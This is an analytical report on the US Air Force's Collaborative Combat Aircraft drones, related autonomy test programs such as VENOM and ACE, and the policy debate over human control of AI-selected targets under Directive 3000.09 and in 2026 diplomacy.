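A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) takes its orders from a person, who may be a pilot in another jet. According to Losey in 2023, the service had CCAs in mind for striking targets, surveillance, jamming enemy signals and acting as decoys. General Atomics' aircraft, which will mainly fight other aircraft, is expected to carry two AIM-120 missiles. Two of these aircraft would add four missiles to the six an F-22 can carry, and could take them closer to the enemy than an F-22 pilot might want to go.

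The main argument for these aircraft is cost. In 2023, Frank Kendall expected a CCA to cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35, or roughly $20–27 million. The Air Force has since spoken of about $30 million, still a third of the price of an F-35, and officials say the program is coming in below that figure, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Kendall wanted the aircraft to be "attritable", meaning that the service could accept losing some in combat.

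If flying at the front of a formation carried a 10 percent risk of loss, the average loss per mission would be $9 million for a $90 million F-35 and $3 million for a $30 million CCA. The F-35's pilot would also be in danger. The CCA's financial advantage would disappear if the enemy shot down CCAs three times as often, or if it took three of them to do the work of one F-35. Both depend largely on the software, so a poor agent could erase the savings.

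### From 1,000 aircraft to 500 by 2032

In 2023, the Air Force was using 1,000 CCAs as a planning figure, and Kendall said that November that the fleet would probably be larger. On 14 September 2026, his successor, Troy Meink, set a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032, which may not be the final size of the fleet. Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, calls this goal a step up from the service's recently stated plans.

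Aviation Week's *USAF Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft* also gives the number 1,000, but for all the new autonomous aircraft the Air Force wants by 2032. Half of them would be Massed Modular Aircraft, a separate, cheaper type meant to replace the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drones.

Reaching even 500 CCAs will be difficult. The goal requires about 83 aircraft a year if they are spread evenly over the six years from 2027 to 2032. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to start buying them in 2027, which would pay for 33 at $30 million each if all of it went to aircraft. If the service ended 2030 with only the 150 it has set as a minimum for the decade, the factories would have to deliver another 350 in two years, or about one every two days.

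### Vengeance and Fury

General Atomics' aircraft is the FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's is the FQ-44A Fury. The F stands for fighter and the Q for an uncrewed aircraft, and a Y in front marks a prototype.

By February 2026, the Air Force was testing mission software on the prototypes, and on February 12 General Atomics announced a semi-autonomous flight by its YFQ-42A. Over the summer, the YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A both flew beside crewed fighters. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, treats these flights as a step toward real teamwork. They were only a step because the pilots in the crewed jets did not control the drones.

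In early October, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026), an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to one YFQ-44A. The aircraft's software carried them out in what the Air Force called dynamic maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. Anduril had already tested this kind of control with software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop methods, as VENOM's engineers did with their own equipment.

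The Air Force will first pair CCAs with the F-22 and is considering several other fighters, including the F-16. In that role, a human pilot would fly the F-16 and give orders to a drone, whereas in a VENOM jet the software flies the F-16 itself.

**Weapons.** *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 18 July, two days after the VENOM announcement, that a YFQ-44A had made the first launch of a real AIM-120 by an Air Force fighter drone. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that the YFQ-42A had since launched an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert. Carrying a missile internally reduces drag and makes an aircraft harder to detect by radar, but the missile has to drop clear of the bay before it can fly.

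The YFQ-42A fired at a "digital target", which exists only as data. Such a test can show that the bay doors open, the missile separates cleanly and the aircraft gives the missile usable information, but not that the CCA would have found a real opponent or chosen a good moment to shoot. A successful launch also doesn't by itself show where the target data came from, though Udinmwen's article presents the July launch as proof that a drone can track and strike targets.

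Anduril completed its first Ohio-built YFQ-44A on 27 July, four months after starting production there (Stassis, 2026, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*). It had originally planned to start manufacturing at that factory in July. General Atomics began building the FQ-42A at about the same time (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In October, General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help build more of them. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*, links the deal to rising Air Force demand.

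Northrop Grumman has flown another CCA design, the YFQ-48A. Stassis (2026) reported that flight in October in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*.

The Air Force expects its first operational CCAs toward the end of the decade. In December, two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, put the distance at about 1,785 miles and note that neither type can refuel in flight. The trip therefore also tested range and planning.

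Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett is director of operations for the Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group in Nevada that works out how the Air Force should use CCAs. He said in September that Emerald Flag would be the first live test of the whole chain of steps in a CCA mission, and the first time CCAs joined older and newer fighters in an attack on enemy air power. He warned that "it'll be small". As of 3 December, the aircraft had arrived but there were no results.

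### Flying the aircraft and running the mission

A CCA's flight software keeps it in the air by moving the control surfaces, managing the engine and holding a course. Its mission software, which the Air Force calls mission autonomy, works out what the aircraft should do and chooses a course that serves the pilot's orders.

For example, an F-22 pilot might order a CCA to guard an area to the east. The mission software would plan a patrol and, if an unknown aircraft appeared, might call for a 90-degree right turn. The flight software would then work out which control surfaces to move, so the mission software wouldn't have to. At 250 meters a second and 3 g, the jet would bank about 70 degrees, turn at 6.4 degrees a second and roll level after about 14 seconds.

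This division also limits the damage from a fault. If the mission software fails, the flight software can still fly the aircraft home, provided it doesn't depend on the part that failed. The VENOM jets similarly separate the agent from the flight control computer.

General Atomics and Anduril supply the aircraft. DefenseScoop names Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of the defense company RTX, as the suppliers of mission autonomy for the first batch. In the prototype tests, Collins provided software for General Atomics' aircraft and Shield AI for Anduril's. Six companies, including these two, are competing for the autonomy work, and DefenseScoop was probably naming only those whose software was already flying.

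Both suppliers connect their software through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a common set of rules for how mission software and aircraft exchange information. The government owns the architecture, so no aircraft manufacturer can deny rivals access to it or charge for its use.

The benefit of a common interface grows with the number of products. If three aircraft designs each needed a custom connection to the software of six suppliers, engineers would have to build and test 18 connections. With a common interface, each aircraft and each supplier would have to meet the standard once, for a total of nine implementations. A seventh supplier would require three more custom connections, but only one more implementation of the standard.

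A common interface doesn't make suppliers fully interchangeable, though. It can ensure that an aircraft can process a command to climb, but not that the command suits that aircraft. A supplier that has trained its agents for years in an accurate simulation of the Fury will also have an advantage over a newcomer. The Air Force could reduce that advantage by owning the simulation and the flight data as well as the interface.

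ACE's agents on the X-62A controlled the stick, rudder and throttle directly, a job that flight software largely does on a CCA. An agent that chooses headings, altitudes and speeds would probably fit the new interface more easily. VENOM's developers therefore have a good reason to train that kind of agent if they want their work to reach CCAs, even if direct control would win a few more dogfights in an F-16.

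### The XQ-67A and communication beyond the horizon

General Atomics based the YFQ-42A on the XQ-67A, an experimental aircraft it built for the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Castrejon, in *AFRL’s XQ-67A makes 1st successful flight*, calls it an "Off-Board Sensing Station", an aircraft that carries sensors for other aircraft. The XQ-67A first flew on 28 February 2024. When AFRL released a video of the flight, it explained that it wanted to develop several "species" of aircraft from one common chassis, or "genus", because it expected this to be quicker and cheaper than starting from scratch each time.

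The XQ-67A also showed early on that such an aircraft could run software from outside its manufacturer. The Aviationist's *General Atomics Demonstrates Autonomy Integration on XQ-67A* (2025) describes a flight with government-owned autonomy software, which General Atomics said could work with other forces through existing tactical networks.

The laboratory and the Experimental Operations Unit more recently flew the XQ-67A over the Nevada Test and Training Range to test autonomous teaming, as Singsit (2026) reported on 3 November in *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming*. The flight took place no later than 27 October, when the laboratory posted about it. It was part of a project called Demonstration of Autonomous Collaborative Platform (ACP) Performance and Effectiveness, or Demon APE.

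The Greek journalist Δημητράτος (2026) reports in *XQ-67A* that, in the test's simulated combat scenarios, the XQ-67A kept in contact with other uncrewed aircraft spread across the area and collected and shared tactical information in real time. The communications worked "beyond line of sight", a term for radio links that differs from "beyond visual range", which describes the distance between opponents.

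Most radio links between aircraft need a clear path, and the curve of the Earth eventually blocks it. For two aircraft at heights h₁ and h₂ in meters, the greatest distance in kilometers is roughly

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Two aircraft flying at 10,000 meters lose direct radio contact when they are about 820 kilometers apart. At 1,000 meters, the limit is about 260 kilometers, and mountains can shorten it further. Beyond that limit, they need a satellite or another aircraft to relay the signal. The XQ-67A has a range of about 3,400 kilometers, so it could easily fly out of direct contact with its team.

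Relaying a signal through a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometers up, would take at least a quarter of a second in each direction. Two jets closing at 600 meters a second get 150 meters nearer in that time. The delay hardly matters for a report that an enemy aircraft is 80 kilometers away, but it would matter for steering in a dogfight. This is one reason a distant operator can give a CCA orders but can't easily fly it in a close fight.

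The published accounts don't give the number of other aircraft, the type of relay or how often messages were lost. The flight is evidence that the Air Force can test links between uncrewed aircraft without VENOM, but not that the aircraft could fight as a team, because sharing a target's position is easier than coordinating which aircraft should attack it.

### What VENOM adds

Times News' *US Air Force launches maiden flight XQ-67A demonstrator drone* (2024) grouped VENOM with the X-62A and the XQ-67A as projects to speed up the arrival of CCAs. In practice, the CCAs overtook it:

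| Date | CCA | VENOM |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Air Force chooses the first two designs | First three F-16s have reached Eglin |
| August–October 2025 | Both prototypes make their first flights | Conversion continues |
| February 2026 | Tests of mission software under way | No modified jet has flown |
| June–July 2026 | YFQ-44A fires a missile; first Ohio-built aircraft | First flights, then an agent in control |
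| October 2026 | F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A | No team flight announced |
| December 2026 | Four aircraft arrive for a large exercise | No team flight announced |

The main objection to VENOM is that the Air Force evidently decided the CCA concept was worth pursuing without waiting for the program's results. According to Losey, the Air Force hoped in 2023 that the experiments would show whether autonomous flight "as envisioned by the CCA concept" could deliver the intended benefits. By the time an agent flew a VENOM jet, Anduril had been producing CCAs for about four months.

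It also wanted VENOM to provide data on how pilots and machines work together. The Experimental Operations Unit can now study this more realistically, with the real aircraft. A VENOM pilot sits in the jet that the agent is flying, feels every maneuver and can take over. An F-22 pilot with a CCA sees it from a distance while flying another aircraft and can only give it orders, so lessons about working with the agent in VENOM may be a poor guide to working with a CCA.

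Being late is less serious for software than for an airframe, however, because the Air Force can load a new agent onto a finished CCA but can't easily change its wing. Most of the 500 aircraft will also be finished after VENOM's planned tests with several jets have begun, so the results could still improve their software.

At $30 million each, 500 CCAs would cost $15 billion. VENOM's planned budget and DARPA's spending on AIR by July 2026 together equal the price of only eight or nine aircraft. If the tests improved the agents enough to save nine CCAs out of 500 in a war, the two programs would roughly pay for themselves. Their value depends on whether the tests can improve the agents in ways that cheaper simulation or the CCAs' own tests can't.

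A pilot aboard lets engineers test an agent that they don't yet trust. If a new agent made a mistake that would destroy the jet once in 200 flights, then over 600 uncrewed flights it would destroy about three jets, worth $90 million in total. With a pilot who caught 19 out of 20 such mistakes, the same agent would destroy a jet about once in 4,000 flights. The real gap is probably smaller, because automatic safety limits could prevent many of the crashes on a CCA too. A crash of a crewed jet could also kill someone.

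Pilots can also explain what is wrong with an agent that hasn't crashed, as they did when Shield AI's agent closed in too fast on the X-62A. Flight data from a CCA might reveal the same fault, but someone would have to know to look for it.

A crewed aircraft is also easier to move around. Trevithick and Altman write that the Federal Aviation Administration strictly limits where uncrewed aircraft can fly, even military ones. For the trip to Florida, the Air Force would have needed clearances, and crewed jets almost certainly accompanied the drones.

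The F-16 lets an agent practice in a fast, agile aircraft. But habits learned in an F-16 could be harmful in a CCA that accelerates, climbs or turns less well.

An invented example shows the problem. Let an aircraft's drag, as a fraction of its weight, be 0.2 + 0.02n², where n is the load factor. In a steady turn at constant height, thrust must equal drag, so the highest load the aircraft can sustain is

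n = √((T/W − 0.2) / 0.02)

With thrust at 90 percent of its weight, the aircraft can sustain 5.9 g, which at 246 meters a second turns it 13.3 degrees a second. With thrust at 50 percent, it can sustain only 3.9 g and turns 8.6 degrees a second at the same speed. After 20 seconds, the aircraft with more thrust has turned about 95 degrees further, enough to reverse who is chasing whom.

If an agent trained in the stronger aircraft flew its usual 5.9 g turn in the weaker one, it would lose the equivalent of about 98 meters of height every second. After ten seconds, it would be almost a kilometer lower or much slower. An agent that reads its own speed and height might detect the loss, but it would not have learned to anticipate it unless its training had included weaker aircraft.

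Long-range tactics should transfer better than dogfighting, since they depend less on turning as tightly as possible and more on when to approach, shoot and leave. But Sun and Tan's simulated F-16 agent did much worse in some aircraft than in others, even with matching flight controllers, so the interface solves only part of the problem. It would be sensible to use the F-16 flights to test an agent's tactical decisions, then retrain the agent in a simulation of each CCA before flying it there.

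The strongest argument for VENOM is that it can fly AI agents with a fighter's own radar and electronic warfare equipment. The published CCA tests have shown flight, teamwork with a crewed jet and the release of missiles, but they have shown little about how well the software finds an enemy with the aircraft's own sensors. DARPA is using VENOM to work on combat beyond visual range, which Aviation Week describes as the "next CCA autonomy challenge".

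The transfer is again uncertain because a CCA may carry a smaller, shorter-range radar than an F-16 or depend more on information from other aircraft. An agent trained with a radar that tracks targets at 80 kilometers could wait too long for a track if its new radar finds them only at 40. General lessons, such as how to search for a lost opponent, should transfer better than exact distances.

Testers could replace an agent in a VENOM jet quickly and easily, which was a clear advantage over conventional aircraft with tightly connected systems. This is a much weaker argument for VENOM now that A-GRA makes agents easier to replace on CCAs. VENOM may still allow faster tests of risky new software, because a pilot is there to take over.

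### From one program to another

The best-documented transfers into CCAs came from other programs. General Atomics based a combat aircraft on the XQ-67A. Shield AI bought the company whose agent won the AlphaDogfight Trials, flew agents on the X-62A under ACE and now supplies mission software for CCAs. Experience from ACE has therefore probably reached the CCA program, but this history doesn't establish that any particular agent or code has, since combat under a human commander requires much that a dogfighting agent never had to do.

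VENOM's link to uncrewed combat aircraft is easiest to document through the people who run its tests. The 40th Flight Test Squadron belongs to the 96th Test Wing, which has led the Emerald Flag exercises since 2020. Mid Bay News reports that the same squadron led a test in which an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie flew with piloted fighters over the Gulf. A tester who has learned to recognize a dangerous agent in an F-16 could use that knowledge in a later CCA test, even if no software is formally transferred.

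Successfully moving an agent from an F-16 to a CCA would be stronger evidence, but there has been little time to try, since agents had been flying the VENOM jets for less than five months by early December 2026. If an AIR agent that has fought at long range in an F-16 can do the same in a Vengeance or a Fury after a few weeks of retraining, with its original flaws already corrected, VENOM will have saved the Air Force a good deal of work. If engineers have to rebuild most of the agent for the new aircraft, the service might have done better to spend the money on more CCAs to test.

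## 2023–2026: trust, human control and the decision to use force

VENOM F-16s generally carry no weapons, while a CCA is built to fire missiles. If an AI agent moved from one to the other, three questions that people often treat as one would need separate answers: whether software may fly the jet, choose the tactics, and decide to fire.

The published accounts of the VENOM flights provide evidence only about flying. ACE's dogfights also tested some tactics, since the agents had to outmaneuver a human opponent, but the weapons were simulated. The CCA launches tested the release of a real missile. No published account describes an agent deciding on its own to attack anyone with a real weapon.

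A commander who lets software choose the tactics also lets it influence how much time people have to stop a shot. A supervisor has about a second to object if the software chooses a fast head-on pass, but may have a minute if it opens the fight from 60 kilometers away.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

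The directive counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous, just like one with the human out of the loop, because both can choose their own targets. If an operator has to choose the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The operator may also choose a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not every aircraft of a certain type.

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon can still do a great deal. It may find and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected and choose when to fire. Applied to an uncrewed fighter, the definitions would probably work like this:

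| Order to the aircraft | Who selects the target | Status under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one particular jet, firing when ready | The pilot giving the order | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack a particular flight of four jets, in any order | The pilot, who selects the group | Semi-autonomous |
| Attack any fighter of a given type in an area | The software | Autonomous, even if the pilot can stop it |
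| Shoot down missiles aimed at the aircraft itself, under supervision | The software | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review |

The directive mainly distinguishes weapons by whether a person or software chooses the target. Software can already time a shot without the weapon counting as autonomous.

Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, unless an exemption applies. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research official. Among other things, the reviewers check that:

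- the weapon can complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask for more input
- its design takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets
- testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior
- lawyers have reviewed it.

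The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of such a waiver within 30 days and to give its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected length of the waiver, according to a summary of the law by AGORA, an archive of AI legislation.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. A fighter that chose its own targets could therefore enter service if it passed both reviews.

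The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it probably does not cover the VENOM jets while they fly without weapons. A CCA able to select its own targets would need both approvals unless it did so only in an exempt role. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether it had received them. DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking the Pentagon how it was carrying out the reviews, and in June 2026 the outlet still called the department "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

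### Why learned software fits the rule awkwardly

The directive calls, where appropriate, for technologies that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Nobody can fully explain a neural network's decisions, but engineers can explain the limits placed on the network and audit a record of its inputs and commands. Whether that meets the requirement depends on how strictly the reviewers read it.

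Frequent updates also make review difficult. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change so much that it no longer fits the original approval. ACE's teams could update an agent within hours, too quickly for three senior officials to review every update. But small changes can add up, even if no single update would look like a new weapon. If each update altered the agent's behavior in 1 percent of situations, independently of earlier updates, 50 updates would have altered it in about 39 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

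The directive partly deals with this by requiring further tests after a change to confirm that critical safety features have not been weakened. An agent could pass those tests even if it had become more likely to attack a doubtful target. To detect that, testers would have to compare each version with the one officials approved, not only with the previous version.

### Whether the rule has changed

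On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. As of early December 2026, no new version is known to have been published, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without publishing it.

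There is a clear case for regular revision, since the 2012 version stood for a decade while agents went from research projects to beating expert pilots in simulation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, and argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the whole chain of systems leading to an attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, but favors an update over a complete rewrite.

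This revision is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the memorandum as quoted by the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any change that shortened testing or limited human judgment.

According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace in allied countries after an accident, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one deliberately. An enemy might do so by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking an allied aircraft.

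Congress may put some of the rules into law, so the Pentagon could not change them on its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement and specify what human judgment requires: supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, a fail-safe that enables manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses.

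The bill does not try to stop autonomous weapons. The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the draft's outright ban covers only the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called on Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act.

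Meanwhile, the Pentagon is organizing to field these weapons faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed forces to begin operating by 1 October 2027. If the rules are still unsettled by then, the command's own practices may affect how much control people keep as much as the directive does.

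### Measuring whether pilots trust an agent

A rule that relies on human judgment works only if people trust the software about as much as it deserves. A pilot who trusts the agent too little wastes its abilities by repeatedly interrupting it, while one who trusts it too much leaves its mistakes uncorrected.

ACE set out to measure this before its agents were ready to fly a jet. In March 2021, DARPA described flights at the University of Iowa in an L-29, a small two-seat jet trainer. An algorithm generated the control inputs, and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out by hand, so that AI seemed to be flying to the pilot being studied in the back. That pilot managed a simulated battle while sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses. The researchers could also compare the time the pilot spent looking outside to check on the aircraft with the time spent on the battle.

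The design cleverly exposed people to real motion and some real danger, which a simulator cannot do, without relying on an unproven agent. Its weakness is that the pilot knew another person was on board and may have been trusting that person. A look outside is also hard to interpret, since it could mean distrust, curiosity or good habits.

DARPA's announcement explained the method but gave no findings, and its public accounts of the later X-62A flights cover maneuvers much more than trust. These sources therefore can't support a claim that ACE increased pilots' trust in AI by a known amount.

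Even with a precise measurement of a pilot's trust, researchers would also need to know how often the agent makes serious mistakes. Suppose a pilot spends 10 percent of the time checking on each of two agents, one that makes a serious mistake in one run out of 1,000 and one that does so in one out of 20. The pilot's trust looks the same in both cases, but it is probably too high for the worse agent. Researchers could test for this by varying an agent's reliability and seeing whether the pilot's checking changes with it.

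Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who flew in the X-62A, proposed something similar in July 2026. Military Times reports that he wanted intensive simulation to record how operators use AI, what they decide and whether their interventions are necessary. Engineers can rerun a simulated fight without the intervention to see what the agent would have done, which they can't know for certain after a real flight.

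Getting agents into everyday use will take more than better measurement. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with them will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Training can teach a pilot what an agent does badly, but the pilot still needs permission to use it and doctrine that defines its role in a fight. The Air Force's large exercises with CCAs are a chance to work on all of this with the real aircraft, as Kendall has also suggested.

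### Kendall's case for letting AI decide

Kendall is blunter than most officials about lethal decisions. In the talk that Military Times reported, he argued that people should "let the AI do it" once AI is better than a person at choosing whom to kill, but added that "you got to be confident of that."

The strongest version of this argument is humanitarian. If software made fewer mistakes than people, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting more deaths of civilians and friendly troops. Kendall pointed out that people get tired and afraid, and that armed people sometimes do harm because of their emotions. He gave the example of a traffic stop, where many Americans might prefer a robot to a police officer because the robot could be programmed never to shoot, or to shoot only under a specific condition.

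The comparison applies quite well to an uncrewed fighter. A pilot who can't identify an approaching aircraft may fire early because waiting could be fatal. If nobody is on board, a commander can make the fighter wait for a clearer identification and accept losing it if the other aircraft turns out to be hostile. The restraint would then come more from the absence of a pilot than from superior intelligence.

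Kendall also wants tests to verify that the software does exactly what it is meant to, and he thinks it should start out better than a person at their best. In 2024, he promised that there would always be human oversight when weapons are used, according to the Associated Press report of his flight, which KSL published as *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*. The two statements are consistent if "oversight" means setting the rules and watching the system, but they conflict if it means approving each attack.

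It would be difficult to establish that an agent attacks the wrong aircraft less often than expert pilots do. If the pilots made this mistake in one engagement out of 1,000, an agent would need about 3,000 engagements without it to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower, by the method applied earlier to Kendall's flight. ACE made only 21 test flights with the X-62A, so almost all of the evidence would have to come from simulation. The worst mistakes may come from situations that nobody thought to simulate, such as a damaged airliner flying an odd course without its radio.

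"Better" also depends on which mistakes matter. Take an invented case of 1,000 decisions:

| | Attacks that should not have happened | Justified attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 2 | 50 |
| AI agent | 4 | 10 |

The agent makes 14 mistakes, 4 wrongful attacks and 10 missed ones, while the human makes 52, 2 wrongful attacks and 50 missed ones. If a wrongful attack counts as w times as bad as a missed one, the agent's total is 4w + 10 and the human's is 2w + 50, so the agent is better only if w is below 20. Testing can't show which is better until someone chooses w, and that is a moral and political choice that can't be made from flight data alone.

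Kendall's condition also depends on who does the testing. The Senate's draft bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against an adaptive enemy. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. With far less independent testing, officials would probably struggle to become more confident in weapons that are harder to test.

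### The critics' objections

Some critics of autonomous weapons would still object if Kendall's tests succeeded. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned of "widespread and serious concerns about ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". Part of this objection concerns dignity. A person who decides to kill can recognize what they are taking from the victim and can refuse. Software matches sensor data to a category, so on this view it treats the victim as an object, even when the match is accurate.

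Higher accuracy doesn't answer that objection, because the objection isn't about accuracy. It does seem much weaker in air combat than against a weapon that targets people on the ground. A human pilot who fires beyond visual range also sees the opponent as a symbol on a display, and the target may be an uncrewed aircraft. But the pilot knows that someone may be in the other cockpit, and the critics would say that this knowledge is what matters.

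If an agent shoots down the wrong aircraft, the commander, the developers and the supervising pilot can each plausibly blame another. The commander may have ordered only a patrol, the developers were not there, and the pilot may have had two seconds to object. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring the people who authorize and operate such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. A court or an investigation would still need to establish what a particular person could have foreseen. The target-selection records in the Senate's draft would help, provided that someone outside the operating unit could examine them.

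**Error.** Aircraft running the same software can also all make the same mistake at once, which human pilots rarely do. If 100 pilots each had an independent 1 percent chance of falling for a decoy, one would be fooled on average, and the chance of ten or more being fooled would be less than one in ten million. If 100 aircraft ran identical software that had a 1 percent chance of being fooled, the average would still be one, but there would be a 1 percent chance that all 100 were fooled together. Comparing average error rates would miss this difference. Using agents from several suppliers would reduce the risk, as long as they had not all learned from the same flawed simulation.

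Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, argued that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop when it should be controlling them. This argument has some merit, since a clear approval process gives developers a route to follow. But without one, a weapon might reach service without any senior official reviewing it.

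In early 2026, the AI developer Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". A supplier's refusal can slow the government down, but it is an unreliable safeguard when other companies will supply the same thing.

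### A supervisor with seconds to act

A common reply to these objections is that a human will always be supervising. How much that helps depends on the time available. If an agent proposes a shot at distance R and has to fire by the time the distance has fallen to r, and the aircraft are closing at speed v, the supervisor has

t = (R − r) / v

If a launch is proposed at 40 kilometers and must happen by 25 kilometers, with the jets closing at 600 meters a second, the supervisor has 25 seconds, enough to look at a display, ask a question and refuse. In a head-on pass with the jets closing at 1,200 miles an hour, a gun attack between 3,000 and 500 feet lasts 1.4 seconds, and the supervisor can do little more than watch.

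The directive's wording supports this conclusion, since it defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that people can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a fight is too fast for that, a person on the loop with a stop button isn't supervising the weapon in any useful sense. The safety pilots in the test jets are in a different position, because they supervise the flying and any mistaken shot is only simulated.

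Supervising several aircraft leaves a pilot less time to consider each proposed attack. If each of N aircraft proposes an attack every T seconds, and the pilot needs s seconds to consider each proposal, the proposals take up Ns / T of the pilot's time. With eight seconds per proposal and one proposal per aircraft every 30 seconds, two aircraft take up 53 percent of the pilot's time and four take up 107 percent, which is more than the pilot has. The pilot also has to fly a fighter. Most people would start approving proposals without really examining them long before the share reached 100 percent.

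A more convincing form of human control would be for a pilot to identify the opponents and approve an attack on them while they are still far away, then let the software handle the close fight. Under the directive, this would be a semi-autonomous use. It keeps a person responsible for choosing the target and leaves the software the decisions that nobody could make in time. But the situation may change after approval. An opponent might turn back, or a friendly aircraft might enter the fight, and the software would have to detect this and respond correctly without help.

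Jamming is a harder problem for this arrangement. If a CCA needs permission to attack and its link fails, its designers can have it hold fire or go ahead. An enemy can disarm a CCA that holds fire by jamming its link, but if the CCA goes ahead, jamming removes the human from the decision when the agent also has the least information from other aircraft. Militaries that expect heavy jamming will be tempted to let the aircraft go ahead. A partial solution is to make approvals expire, so that a CCA may still attack the jets its pilot selected a minute ago but may not select new ones.

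### The diplomacy of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The Harvard clinic lists the United States, China, Russia, Israel, India and the United Kingdom among the countries that had consistently resisted calls to negotiate a binding agreement. The talks require consensus, so a single government can block a result.

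UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that operate without human control. The group of experts leading the talks was scheduled to meet that year in March and in late August and early September, before a review conference of the convention in November. Its task was to draft the elements of a possible agreement without deciding beforehand whether the agreement would be binding. As of early December, no treaty of the kind Guterres wanted is known to exist.

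The United States and China also discussed the subject directly when President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In its own account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

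The two accounts are similar enough to suggest that the leaders did discuss human control, but they are not evidence of a shared commitment with a definite meaning. A human is "involved" whether a pilot approves every missile or a commander activates a weapon that then chooses its own targets for an hour. The commander's weapon would count as autonomous under Directive 3000.09, and both governments could permit it while claiming to respect what Bessent described.

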